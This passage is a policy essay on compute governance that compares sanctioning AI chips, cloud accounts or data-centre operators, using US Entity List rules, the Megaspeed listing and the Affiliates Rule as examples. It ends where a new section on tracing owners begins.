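# Choosing What to Sanction in Compute Governance: Chips, Cloud Accounts or Data-Centre Operators

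## What a sanctions listing does and what could be listed

Compute governance is the attempt to steer the development of artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware that runs it. Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips at a time, in data centres that few organisations can afford. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk made the early case for governing AI through these chips, on the grounds that fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make them, American companies designed them, and a government could track them with the tools it already uses for other physical goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, had by then begun to restrict their export. Its first rule, in October 2022, dealt with China. The second (BIS, 2023) covered more countries and rewrote the technical definition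 of a controlled chip.

A government can restrict a whole country's access to computing power, but to keep it from particular users it usually draws up a list. A listing, also called a designation, is an official act that names a party or thing and restricts dealings with it. The unit of listing is the kind of thing the list names. For AI computing power, the three main candidates are the individual chip, identified by its serial number, the account through which a customer rents computing power over the internet, and the company that runs the data centre. Each kind of listing can be evaded, since the holder of a barred chip can sell it, the holder of a barred account can open another, and a barred company can deal through a middleman. How well these evasions work depends partly on the listing's legal effect and partly on which identifiers exist between the chip factory and the final user.

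### How a listing works in law

The main American instrument is the Entity List, which dates from February 1997. It first named parties that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025). The grounds have since widened to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and where appropriate the Treasury, decides which parties to add or remove. The committee needs only a reasonable belief that a party poses a significant risk, not proof that it broke a rule.

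The legal duty falls on the supplier. The operative words of the BIS regulation are "you may not, without a license from BIS", and "you" means anyone who exports the item, ships it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a country. The duty applies when a listed entity is a party to the transaction as buyer, forwarding agent, recipient or end user, so a listed company also cannot lawfully act as somebody else's purchasing agent unless BIS grants a licence. A supplier who ships anyway risks civil and criminal penalties. The listing does not order the listed company to do or stop doing anything, although a front company that buys on its behalf probably commits the separate offence of aiding a violation.

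Foreign suppliers have the same duty, because US jurisdiction attaches to the goods. It covers advanced AI chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, wherever they are made, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains. The article also distinguishes a licence requirement from a ban, which news reports tend to confuse. Since November 2026 a supplier has needed a licence to send such chips to most buyers in Malaysia, listed or not. Listing the cloud company Megaspeed added a presumption of denial, which means BIS refuses an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it. Most entries on the list carry that policy, though some cover only certain goods, and BIS notes that exporters can always apply.

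A listing therefore most directly stops new supply. Its effect on services and payments is narrower. BIS states that the export rules do not in themselves forbid a bank from wiring money to a listed party, but they do forbid anyone from financing or servicing an item while knowing that it has been or will be exported in violation of the rules. The Entity List also does not bar purchases from a listed company, though BIS treats such a purchase as a warning sign that calls for extra checks. The Treasury's separate list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons restricts financial dealings much more heavily. It freezes the named party's property within US reach and generally forbids Americans from dealing with that party at all. The two lists rest on different legal powers, and a party can be on just one of them.

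Chips already in place are the largest gap. The Entity List restricts only the movement of goods, software or technology to somebody, so a server installed lawfully before the listing can keep running there without breaching it. A replacement part is a new shipment and needs a licence. Goods in transit at the time of listing may get a grace period. Under a 2024 listing rule, summarised by trade-policy adviser Scott Diamond for the law firm Thompson Hine, shipments already in transit could go ahead on the old terms until November 22 of that year, and anything later needed a licence. If a listing does shut down installed machines, it does so through the reactions of other companies. *DayOne Reportedly Cut Ties With Speedmatrix*, an article on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET, describes a case in which a data-centre landlord reportedly moved to end a listed tenant's lease.

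BIS can list an address without naming a party when several listed companies share it or when the agency does not know who trades from it. Every company that uses the address then falls under the licence requirement, so whether two written addresses match becomes a legal question. In BIS's invented examples, an exporter should treat "123 Queens Road East" and "123 Queens Street East" in the same Hong Kong building as one address, and should do the same when a building name is missing or a street is spelt differently. An exporter who cannot tell whether two addresses differ should assume that they match.

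A listed party that wants to be removed must submit a written request in English, with supporting documents. BIS reviews the request first, and the committee then has 30 days from receiving it to decide. The restrictions stay in force until a notice of removal appears in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

### Names, uses and approved parties

A list of names works only against parties the government has already identified, so it misses newly founded companies. Two other legal forms address this weakness in different ways, and US chip rules use both alongside the Entity List.

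An end-use control requires a licence because of what an item will be used for, regardless of who receives it. The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is an end-use control on chips bound for any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Officials do not have to name the data centre first. The supplier has to find out how the data centre is used, and its liability depends on what it knew or had reason to know. Unlike the Entity List, an end-use control can also apply to chips that have already been delivered. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already in a foreign data centre can come to need authorisation if the use of their computing capacity changes.

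A list of approved parties reverses the default by letting those on it receive or make the goods on easier terms and requiring everyone else to get a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes two such lists in the November rule, one of approved chip designers and one of preapproved entities in the United Arab Emirates. An evader can't get around this kind of list by registering a new company, and must instead work through an approved one or take control of it. But the list burdens honest newcomers. Holland & Knight note that designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify for the rule's "authorized" category and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

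Governments mix these forms of listing. The BIS rule *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) both added names to the Entity List and removed companies from the register of validated end users, an older list of approved recipients.

### From the designer to the tenant

The identifiers that a list could use are created at different points in a chip's life. For example, Nvidia designs the H100, a common AI chip, in the United States, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates it. A server maker mounts the chip with seven others in a server, a distributor sells the server, and an owner buys it. A colocation host supplies the building, power and cooling, which is how the Malaysian company YTL Power describes its own role in The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). An operator runs the server and sells or rents its computing power,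 sometimes to a reseller, who rents it on. The final tenant uses that computing power, perhaps from another continent. One company may fill several of these roles, and the large cloud providers often own and run the servers and own the building.

| Step | What identifies it | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Designer and foundry | Unique number on each chip | The manufacturer |
| Server maker | Serial number of the server; numbers of the chips inside | The server maker |
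| Distributor | Company registration, delivery address, invoice | The distributor, its supplier and customs |
| Owner | Company registration, proof of purchase | The owner and any lender |
| Colocation host | Address of the building, lease, power contract | The host |
| Operator | Company registration, business address | The company registry; the host, as landlord |
| Reseller | Company registration, account with the operator | The operator |
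| Tenant | Account, contact details, payment details | Whoever bills the tenant |

Only the number on a chip identifies the chip directly. Asterisk described such numbers in 2023 as relatively hard to remove, and a manufacturer can also fuse an identifier into the silicon. A list of server numbers identifies the chips inside the servers only if the maker has recorded which chips went into which machine. The host sees sealed cabinets and an electricity meter. It knows who rents the space but may know nothing about who uses the machines.

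Data-centre operators identify their tenants by contract rather than by physical identifiers such as chip serial numbers. A tenant never handles the chips and has no reason to know their serial numbers. Only the operator's records link a particular machine to a particular customer. If the customer buys through a reseller, those records show only the reseller's account, and only the reseller knows who is paying.

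Company registration is easier for outsiders to follow because registries are often public. The Business Times used filings at the Companies Commission of Malaysia to trace ownership within the Megaspeed group. Such filings list owners and directors, but not where the chips are or who rents them. Malaysia has been drafting a law that would fill some of these gaps. According to the Chinese version of the same Business Times article, data-centre operators would have to disclose the location of their sites, the identity of operators and very large customers, their imports of AI chips and their electricity use.

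### Measuring computing power

Serial numbers and registrations say which chip or company is meant. They give no idea of how much computing power is at stake, and for that the US rules use total processing performance, or TPP. The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works on. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different levels of precision comparable. The calculation adds up all the processing units on the chip, uses the speed for ordinary "dense" arithmetic rather than the higher figure that manufacturers quote for data full of zeros, and takes the bit length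 that gives the highest result.

For the H100, Tom's Hardware's *The tale of Nvidia's HGX H20* gives a dense speed of 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure already counts each multiply-and-add step twice, so MacTOPS is 990, and

TPP = 2 × 990 × 8 = 15,840.

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most tightly controlled class, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. The class also includes smaller chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance is high for their area. Nvidia built the H20 from the same silicon as the H100 to stay under the 2023 limits. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. The November 2026 rule did not change these technical parameters,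 according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

TPP can also be summed over many chips to describe a whole data centre. A thousand H100s come to 15,840,000 TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a TechCrunch estimate that the November rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 750 H100s. Dividing the threshold by 15,840 TPP per chip gives 758, which is consistent with that estimate.

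### Five tests for a unit of listing

The choice between listing a chip, an account or a company depends on five factors, which do not all favour the same option.

The first question is whether the identifier still works after a sale, because an entry is useful only while it identifies what the government meant to list. When a server is sold, each chip in it keeps its manufacturer's number, but the name on the original purchase invoice is still the old owner's.

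Taking on a new identity also requires money and time and loses the evader some business. An evader will accept these losses if they are small compared with the value of the computing power. After the United States restricted the Chinese server maker Sugon in 2019, the company's leaders formed Nettrix, which used Sugon's technology and customer base, according to a New York Times account cited in TechRepublic's *China's AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*.

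It also matters who can check the identifier. Suppliers have the legal duty, so they must be able to check it at the time of the deal, and inspectors must be able to check it afterwards. Any exporter can compare the address on an order with a published list, but only the company that bills a tenant can see which bank card paid for which login.

The fourth test is what the listing stops in practice, which could be the next shipment, repairs, or use of the machines that same day. Refusing an export licence leaves installed servers running, but closing a cloud account ends whatever its holder was doing through it.

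The last consideration is the harm from a mistaken listing, which may fall on the party named, on its customers, or on a stranger who later buys the listed item or moves into the listed building. Officials list on suspicion of risk, so some entries will be wrong, and the harm grows the longer they take to correct. In November 2025, BIS's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) removed one Chinese entity, and six aliases attached to another, after additional information persuaded the agency that they posed no significant risk.

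## Megaspeed: listing a data-centre operator

In November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out the computing power of Nvidia chips, and six companies linked to it. Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Straits Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*. The listing's effect therefore depends heavily on what happens to the machines the group already has.

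### Origin, names and owners

Megaspeed was founded in 2015 as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road Holdings, a Chinese video-game company. It was first called 7Road International, according to business filings described in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Accounts of 7Road's ties to the Chinese state differ. Tom's Hardware, summarising a New York Times investigation of October 2025, describes 7Road as a gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors, while the US senator Tom Cotton has called it a cloud company owned by the Chinese government.

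Megaspeed changed hands twice in 2023. Thairath Online reports that 7Road sold the subsidiary to Huang Le Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company, about five months after the first US chip controls. Alice Huang, a businesswoman whose Chinese name is Huang Le, controlled the buyer. The subsidiary took the name Megaspeed International in March. In November, Huang Le Ltd. sold it to Swiftdata, a Singapore company only a few weeks old. Four days after that sale, Nvidia appointed Megaspeed an official cloud partner. Swiftdata's owner, Tan Yong Pong, now runs Megaspeed.

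Megaspeed's total assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million, according to the filings that Khaleej Times describes. The company had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, according to Thairath Online, so it needed outside money to buy assets on that scale. Some of that money came from a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba.

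Public registers gave a supplier only limited help in finding out who was behind Megaspeed. They show that Alice Huang was a director from March to November 2023, but US investigators interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left that August. Swiftdata moved its registered address to a unit in a Singapore business complex in April 2026. When a Straits Times reporter visited that November, an interior design firm occupied the unit. Its co-founder said that the firm had been the sole occupier for more than four years and that he had never heard of Swiftdata or Megaspeed. All three firms have the same company secretary, which may explain how the address came to be on Swiftdata's record. If BIS had listed the address without a name, as its rules allow, the licence requirement would have applied to the design firm.

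### From first suspicion to listing

The Commerce and Justice Departments gave their account of the case in a joint statement in mid-November 2026. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring of chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed. Legal 500's law firm commentary *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that such a broad request lets officials examine a distributor's or reseller's dealings through the manufacturer's files before they contact that company.

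In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company in Singapore with local police and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. The joint statement announced no charges against Megaspeed.

BIS filed the listing rule, Federal Register document 2026-23999, on November 23, 2026. The statement gives only the year the inquiry began, so the longest delay can be calculated only as a range.

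| Event | Date | Time until the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce opens its investigation | 2024 | Between 23 and 35 months |
| Investigators ask Nvidia for sales records | May 2025 | About 18 months |
| On-site check; Nvidia stops selling | June 2025 | About 17 months |
| Senator Cotton writes to Commerce | October 13, 2025 | Just over 13 months |

The Straits Times dates the start of the American inquiry to late 2024, which would make the full delay about two years.

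Nvidia's "no sell" decision filled part of that gap, but it is unclear how much. Chris McGuire, a China technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that Megaspeed kept buying chips afterwards. He also asked whether Nvidia's ban covered two subsidiaries, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International, but Commerce did not answer, according to *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on the conservative American site RedState. If the ban named only the parent, a subsidiary could have placed the next order. The ban also bound only Nvidia, whereas an Entity List entry is public and would also bind the server makers and distributors that hold Nvidia chips. Those companies could not have learned from government lists that Nvidia had dropped Megaspeed.

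Commerce has not explained why it waited. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted for months to list the company and that Commerce "has the pen". RedState, citing The New York Times, also reports that the Justice Department at one point asked the BIS agents to pause their work. Commerce maintains that its agents followed procedure. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Democrats in Congress have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia influenced the investigation.

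After the agents questioned Megaspeed's chief executive in person in June 2025, BIS had little reason to delay a listing to avoid alerting the company. It also didn't need proof of a violation. A more general freeze on listings probably explains part of the delay. BIS added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed rule, and The Korea Times, citing Reuters, reports that the government had also held off listing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had warned about the freeze, arguing that buying networks keep moving to new intermediaries, so a list that stops growing covers fewer of the companies that matter.

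Political pressure to list Megaspeed peaked in November 2026, after a series of news reports. Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a bill that would force a decision on listing the company within 30 days. Nothing in the public record shows that BIS had new evidence about the chips when it acted.

The listing took effect when BIS made the rule available for public inspection. Shipments already in transit could proceed under the old terms if they were completed within 30 days, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. Counted from November 23, that period ended on December 23, 2026.

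### The seven companies

The rule lists the companies by country. Press reports disagree about which country some of them belong under, so the second column below follows the rule as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

| Company | Heading in the rule | Reported connection |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | The main company |
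| Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Owns all of Megaspeed International |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited | Singapore | Alibaba subsidiary that financed the group |
| Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd | Malaysia | Wholly owned subsidiary that runs servers in Malaysia |
| MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | Malaysia | Subsidiary in 2024, under another shareholder by 2026 |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Indonesian subsidiary |
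| Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Thailand | Shares Megaspeed's name and its earlier name |

BIS did not publish a reason for each name. A Commerce official told reporters only that the other six all had some link to Megaspeed, so the specific reasons have to come from company records and press reports.

The listings of Swiftdata and Speedmatrix are the easiest to explain. Swiftdata owns Megaspeed and could have ordered chips in its own name if it had not been listed too. Speedmatrix leases space in Malaysian data centres, so a supplier would probably see its name on a delivery there. The group could also send orders to the Indonesian and Thai companies.

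PT Megaspeed International has caused the most confusion. "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company, and The Business Times describes the firm as Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, but the rule lists it under Malaysia. The Malaysian trade ministry replied that the company is not a Malaysian entity and neither runs a data centre in Malaysia nor leases space in one. The listing and the ministry's reply can both be correct if BIS relied on something other than the place of registration, such as an address the company has used. Malaysiakini's *Mida orders data centre operators to block seven US-blacklisted entities* then reported the ministry's remark without the "PT", which turned it into a statement about the Singapore parent. A supplier checking orders against the list could make the same mistake, because the two names differ only by "PT".

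The rule gives "7Road International" as an alias of both the Singapore company and the Thai one. The Singapore company used that name before March 2023. Old contracts, customer accounts and invoices may still carry it, and an exporter who searches only for "Megaspeed" would miss them. The alias does not cover 7Road Holdings, the Chinese company that sold the business in 2023, and neither it nor Huang Le Ltd. is among the seven.

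Listing companies by name lets officials cover a company such as MSFusion even when its ownership is unclear. Megaspeed described MSFusion as a wholly owned subsidiary in 2024, but Malaysian filings show that by 2026 its only shareholder was WFCT Cayman Holdings, The Business Times reports. A rule that covered subsidiaries by ownership would have missed MSFusion unless someone could identify the Cayman company's owner. BIS could list MSFusion without knowing who that was. But if the sale was genuine, BIS may have listed a company that no longer has any connection to Megaspeed. MSFusion denies any equity relationship with Megaspeed or its subsidiaries and says that Alice Huang never held a position at MSFusion. The filings are consistent with the denial of an equity relationship if it refers to the present, but they don't show whether the new shareholder is independent of Megaspeed.

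Apex is a lender rather than an operator. According to The Business Times, it lent money to the group through Speedmatrix, which pledged its computer equipment and intellectual property as collateral. If Speedmatrix failed to repay, Apex might be able to claim the machines. The parties would now need a licence to hand them over, because this would be a transfer within Malaysia to a listed company.

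Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, already fell under the licence requirement for advanced chips before it was listed. Since November 2023, as The National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) explains, suppliers have needed a licence to send such chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is. The listing extends the requirement to every item under US export jurisdiction, including ordinary software and office equipment. It also alerts exporters who would not have traced Apex to Alibaba, although the rule itself does not mention Alibaba.

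The rule, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, bases all seven entries on a significant risk that the companies are involved in diverting advanced chips or will become involved. BIS did not claim that any diversion had taken place, and it did not name the chips or the possible recipients. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, and it has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that Alibaba called the inclusion of Apex a mistake and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Alibaba has promised to use every legal means to defend its reputation.

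### The dispute over Footnote 4

McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council under President Biden, objected to the listing on the day it appeared. None of the seven entries has a Footnote 4 mark, and he argued that without one the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia's AI processors.

His argument depends on where the chips are made. An Entity List entry covers items "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. American-made goods are subject to these regulations wherever they are. Goods made abroad are generally subject to them only if they contain enough controlled American content or fall under a foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to foreign goods made with American technology. Some of these rules depend on the item and others on the buyer. Footnote 4 applies a buyer-based rule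 to the company it marks, which brings a much wider range of foreign-made goods under US control when that company is a party to the deal. Commerce had used the footnote for Chinese companies it listed over their access to advanced AI processors. McGuire concluded that the Megaspeed entries would not cover most of Nvidia's processors, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

BIS rejected this reading. Its spokesperson, Thomas Wackman, said that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful wherever the chip was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. A Commerce official added that existing rules already gave the agency jurisdiction over all AI chips shipped abroad. Tom's Hardware identifies the main rule as section 734.9(h) of the regulations. This item-based foreign direct product rule covers advanced computing chips made anywhere and sent anywhere. BIS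 kept that worldwide scope when it amended the regulations on November 19.

BIS has the stronger argument on advanced chips. The entries apply to all items subject to the regulations, and section 734.9(h) makes an advanced Nvidia processor subject to the regulations even if it has never been in the United States. Wackman's "unlawful" should read "unlawful without a licence", though BIS would rarely grant one under a presumption of denial. If McGuire were right, the listing would add no restriction on chips made in Taiwan. Megaspeed's supply would then depend on the separate licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, which carries no presumption of denial.

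Under BIS's reading, Megaspeed could still buy foreign-made lower-performance graphics processors, networking chips and other data-centre hardware if these fall outside US jurisdiction. An operator that already has thousands of advanced chips may need networking and other supporting hardware more than new processors, because a cluster can't run without switches, cables and working power supplies. American-made parts now require a licence, but foreign equivalents may not. A Footnote 4 designation would extend the licence requirement to more of those foreign parts.

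The omission also makes the listing depend on section 734.9(h), a rule that is not specific to Megaspeed. If BIS later narrowed that rule to fewer countries, the entries would lose much of their effect on Taiwanese-made chips even if no one amended them. Footnote 4 would have tied jurisdiction to the named companies themselves. McGuire suggested that Commerce either left it out by mistake or deliberately chose a narrower restriction, and Commerce has not said which.

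### Chips already in Malaysia

The Entity List does not apply to machines that are already installed, so neither reading of Footnote 4 affects a server already running in Malaysia. The November end-use rule can apply to such a server if its use changes, but it would do so even if BIS had never listed Megaspeed.

The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips on Alibaba's behalf at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, in a building owned by the YTL group. This allegation differs from smuggling because Alibaba could have used the chips over the internet without any of them leaving Malaysia. According to MeriTalk, US controls on advanced chips concentrated on shipment until November 2026, which left a gap for companies that rented computing power abroad. Malaysian officials said on November 13 that they were working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any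 chips. Even if it had not, that would not show who had been using the chips that stayed in Malaysia.

On November 20, YTL Power called reports that its data centres had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue". It said its colocation services in Johor complied with Malaysian law and US trade controls. The denial addresses chip transfers more directly than remote access, which a host may be unable to see.

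A host, however, can turn the servers off, or at least refuse to house them. The day after the listing, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that the Malaysian Investment Development Authority, the government's investment agency, would advise every data-centre operator in the country "not to host, lease space to, (or) provide services to" the seven companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. Malaysiakini called this an order in its headline, but the ministry used the word "advising" and mentioned no penalty for hosts that kept serving the companies. It threatened action only against those who had broken existing laws.

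The advice goes further than the American rule because it applies to the building rather than the goods. An operator that loses its lease also loses its electricity and network connection, so every chip it has in that building stops working, whether or not the original export was lawful. Under the US listing alone, the operator could keep running the same chips until they wore out. Malaysia also has more reason than most countries to give such advice, because its data-centre industry depends on American chips and it has more than half of the data-centre capacity under construction among the South-east Asian countries that the market research firm DC Byte counts. Singapore's government, by contrast, says that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it acts against fraud and breaches of its own laws. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said after the listing that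 he did not want companies to use Singapore to evade American rules.

At least one host appears to have acted quickly. DayOne, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia, reportedly told its lenders on November 24 that it was cutting ties with Speedmatrix, which leased 18 megawatts of capacity from it. *DayOne Reportedly Cut Ties With Speedmatrix*, which relies on unnamed sources quoted by The Edge Malaysia, says DayOne expected to end the arrangement formally within 90 days, or by February 22, 2027 if counted from November 24. DayOne had not commented publicly. Assuming each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 18 megawatts would power about 13,000 of these chips, although Speedmatrix may not have filled the space.

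DayOne reportedly told its lenders on the day of the ministry's announcement, so the American listing may have been reason enough. A data-centre company needs bank loans and a steady supply of American equipment, and both could become harder to get if it keeps a listed customer. The Malaysian advice gives a hesitant host another reason to act and makes it harder for the host to claim ignorance. But the advice is not binding, and a host with a profitable lease and no need for new American hardware could ignore it.

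Ending a lease also has drawbacks. Any lawful customers of Speedmatrix would lose their computing power too, although nobody has listed or accused them. Speedmatrix would also have to move the machines. It could sell them to an unlisted company without breaching the Entity List, although other US rules could still require a licence. The new owner could then apply for space at another data centre. Since July 2025 anyone who wants to take high-performance American AI chips out of Malaysia has needed a Malaysian permit, which gives customs some control over exports. But thousands of chips would still leave a known address, and officials would have to trace them again.

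## New subsidiaries and new names: listing by ownership or headquarters

BIS had to name the Megaspeed companies one by one because an Entity List entry currently covers only the named company and any branches that are not separate legal entities. Lawyers call this the "legally distinct" standard. Suppliers may treat a separately registered subsidiary as unlisted, though another rule may still require a licence because of the item, the country or the intended use. Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, describes the resulting "whack-a-mole" problem, in which listed parties kept creating affiliates and BIS had to keep adding them.

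In October 2023 BIS listed Shanghai Biren Technology, a Chinese designer of AI chips, along with more than half a dozen of its subsidiaries. Biren then formed two more, Shanghai Biren Semiconductor Technology and Shanghai Aoyan Technology, both of which registered chip design as part of their business. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and ownership risks, found that neither was on the list a year and a half later. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of large language models, set up a wholly owned subsidiary about five weeks after its own listing. The new company had paid-in capital of 450 million yuan ($63 million) and shared some of its parent's leaders.

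Kharon calls these cases diversion risks and does not report that any of the three new companies bought American technology. It also says that the Biren subsidiaries face no US restrictions. This is overstated for AI chips, because suppliers already need a licence to send advanced chips to anyone in China. The missing entries matter more for ordinary equipment and software, which the country rules mostly do not restrict.

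Inspur, a Chinese server maker, had a California subsidiary of the same name. The subsidiary renamed itself Aivres after BIS listed Inspur Group companies in March 2023, according to a CBS News investigation summarised in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia sells advanced AI chips to US firms owned by Chinese companies*. Aivres is not on the list, and Nvidia ranks it as an "elite" partner, its highest tier. The new name made no legal difference, since the subsidiary was already a separate legal person. But exporters screen customers by comparing names, and a search for "Inspur" might no longer flag it. A listed company stays bound by its entry after changing its name, though suppliers may not recognise it until BIS adds the new name as an alias.

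### The Affiliates Rule

BIS tried to avoid having to name each subsidiary with the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025. The rule extends a listed party's licence requirement to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more. An owner counts if it is on the Entity List, on BIS's list of military end users, or on the part of the Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals list that BIS backs with export controls. Stakes held by owners on different lists count together towards the 50%. Gibson Dunn gives the example of a company with a 20% owner from the first list, a 20% owner from the second and a 10% owner from the third, for a total of 50%.

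An exporter checks indirect ownership one company at a time, from the top of the ownership chart down, without multiplying percentages. A company becomes restricted if listed or already restricted parties together hold at least half of it. Its whole stake in each company below it then counts as restricted ownership. In the following example, Alpha and Beta are invented listed companies, and Holdco and Server Co are unlisted foreign ones.

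| Case | Who owns what | Restricted share | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step chain | Alpha owns 50% of Holdco; Holdco owns 50% of Server Co | 50% of Holdco; 50% of Server Co | Both companies |
| The same chain after a sale | Alpha owns 49% of Holdco; Holdco owns 50% of Server Co | 49% of Holdco; 0% of Server Co | Neither |
| Two listed owners | Alpha and Beta each own 25% of Server Co | 25% + 25% = 50% | Server Co |
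| Two listed owners after a sale | Alpha owns 25% of Server Co, Beta 24% | 25% + 24% = 49% | No |

The rule's results look odd when compared with Alpha's economic interest, which is found by multiplying the stakes at each step. In the two-step chain, Alpha's interest in Server Co is only 25%, half of a half, yet the rule covers the company. If Alpha held 49% of Holdco and Holdco held all of Server Co, Alpha's interest would be 49%, but the rule would cover neither company. A listed owner with exactly half of a holding company can therefore take it and its subsidiaries outside the rule by selling a 1% stake in it to an unlisted buyer. Selling to Beta, which is also listed, would leave the total at 50%.

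When a company's listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply to the company, regardless of the size of each stake. In BIS's example, one listed owner holds 35% and another holds 15%, and the company is subject to the 15% owner's restrictions because they are stricter.

If the rule had been in force in November 2026, listing Swiftdata would also have covered Megaspeed International and Speedmatrix, which are below it in the ownership chain. Thompson Hine points out that the rule extends from a listed company to the companies it owns, but not to its owners, so listing Speedmatrix alone would have left its owners free to place orders. BIS would still have had to name Apex and MSFusion, because Swiftdata is not known to own either.

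BIS added Red Flag 29 to its published warning signs for exporters. It requires a supplier who knows or suspects that a foreign party has a listed owner to determine the percentage owned or apply for a licence. If BIS finds that the stake is below 50%, it returns the application without acting on it. Liability is strict, so a supplier who calculates 45% in good faith and ships has still broken the rule if the true figure is 50%. Checking names is no longer enough, because the government's consolidated screening list does not include listed parties' affiliates.

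The rule is based on ownership rather than control, because BIS thought control too hard to measure. It would not cover a company in which a listed company held 49% of the shares and most of the board seats. Large minority stakes and shared directors are warning signs that call for more checks, but a supplier who resolves them can ship.

In 2020, BIS listed Graham Avery, a British aviation businessman, over an alleged scheme to buy helicopters for an Iranian military user. He denied any knowledge of the scheme. Kharon found in British corporate records that on October 1, 2025, two days after BIS announced the rule, Avery transferred his full ownership of The Pine Estate Management to a relative and a close associate, half each. The listed share fell from 100% to zero, which took the company outside the rule. The timing may be a coincidence, since Avery had been passing companies to relatives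 and associates since 2020 and there is no sign that this one deals in chips. Still, any owner could make the same simple share transfer.

An unlisted owner can start a new company that the 50% test doesn't cover, without transferring anything. In July 2021, BIS listed Beijing E-Science, a supplier of laboratory equipment, but not the man who held a majority of it through another company. Kharon found that seven days after the listing, he founded Microblox Technology at the same Beijing address, in a similar line of business. He owns all of Microblox, but because he is not on the Entity List himself, the 50% test doesn't connect the two sister companies. In 2024, a German company announced a distribution agreement with Microblox.

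The Affiliates Rule also leaves out affiliates in the United States, so it would not have covered Aivres even if Inspur owned every share.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule on November 10, 2025, after six weeks in force. The suspension was to last a year, but *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) moved its end from November 9, 2026 to January 10, 2027. If BIS does nothing more, the rule returns on that date. Its terms could still change, because BIS has not yet considered the public comments on the rule and plans to do so in later rulemakings. The rule's effect is hard to judge from its six weeks in force, because a temporary licence exempted many joint ventures and shipments to partner countries throughout.

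### The cost of tracing owners

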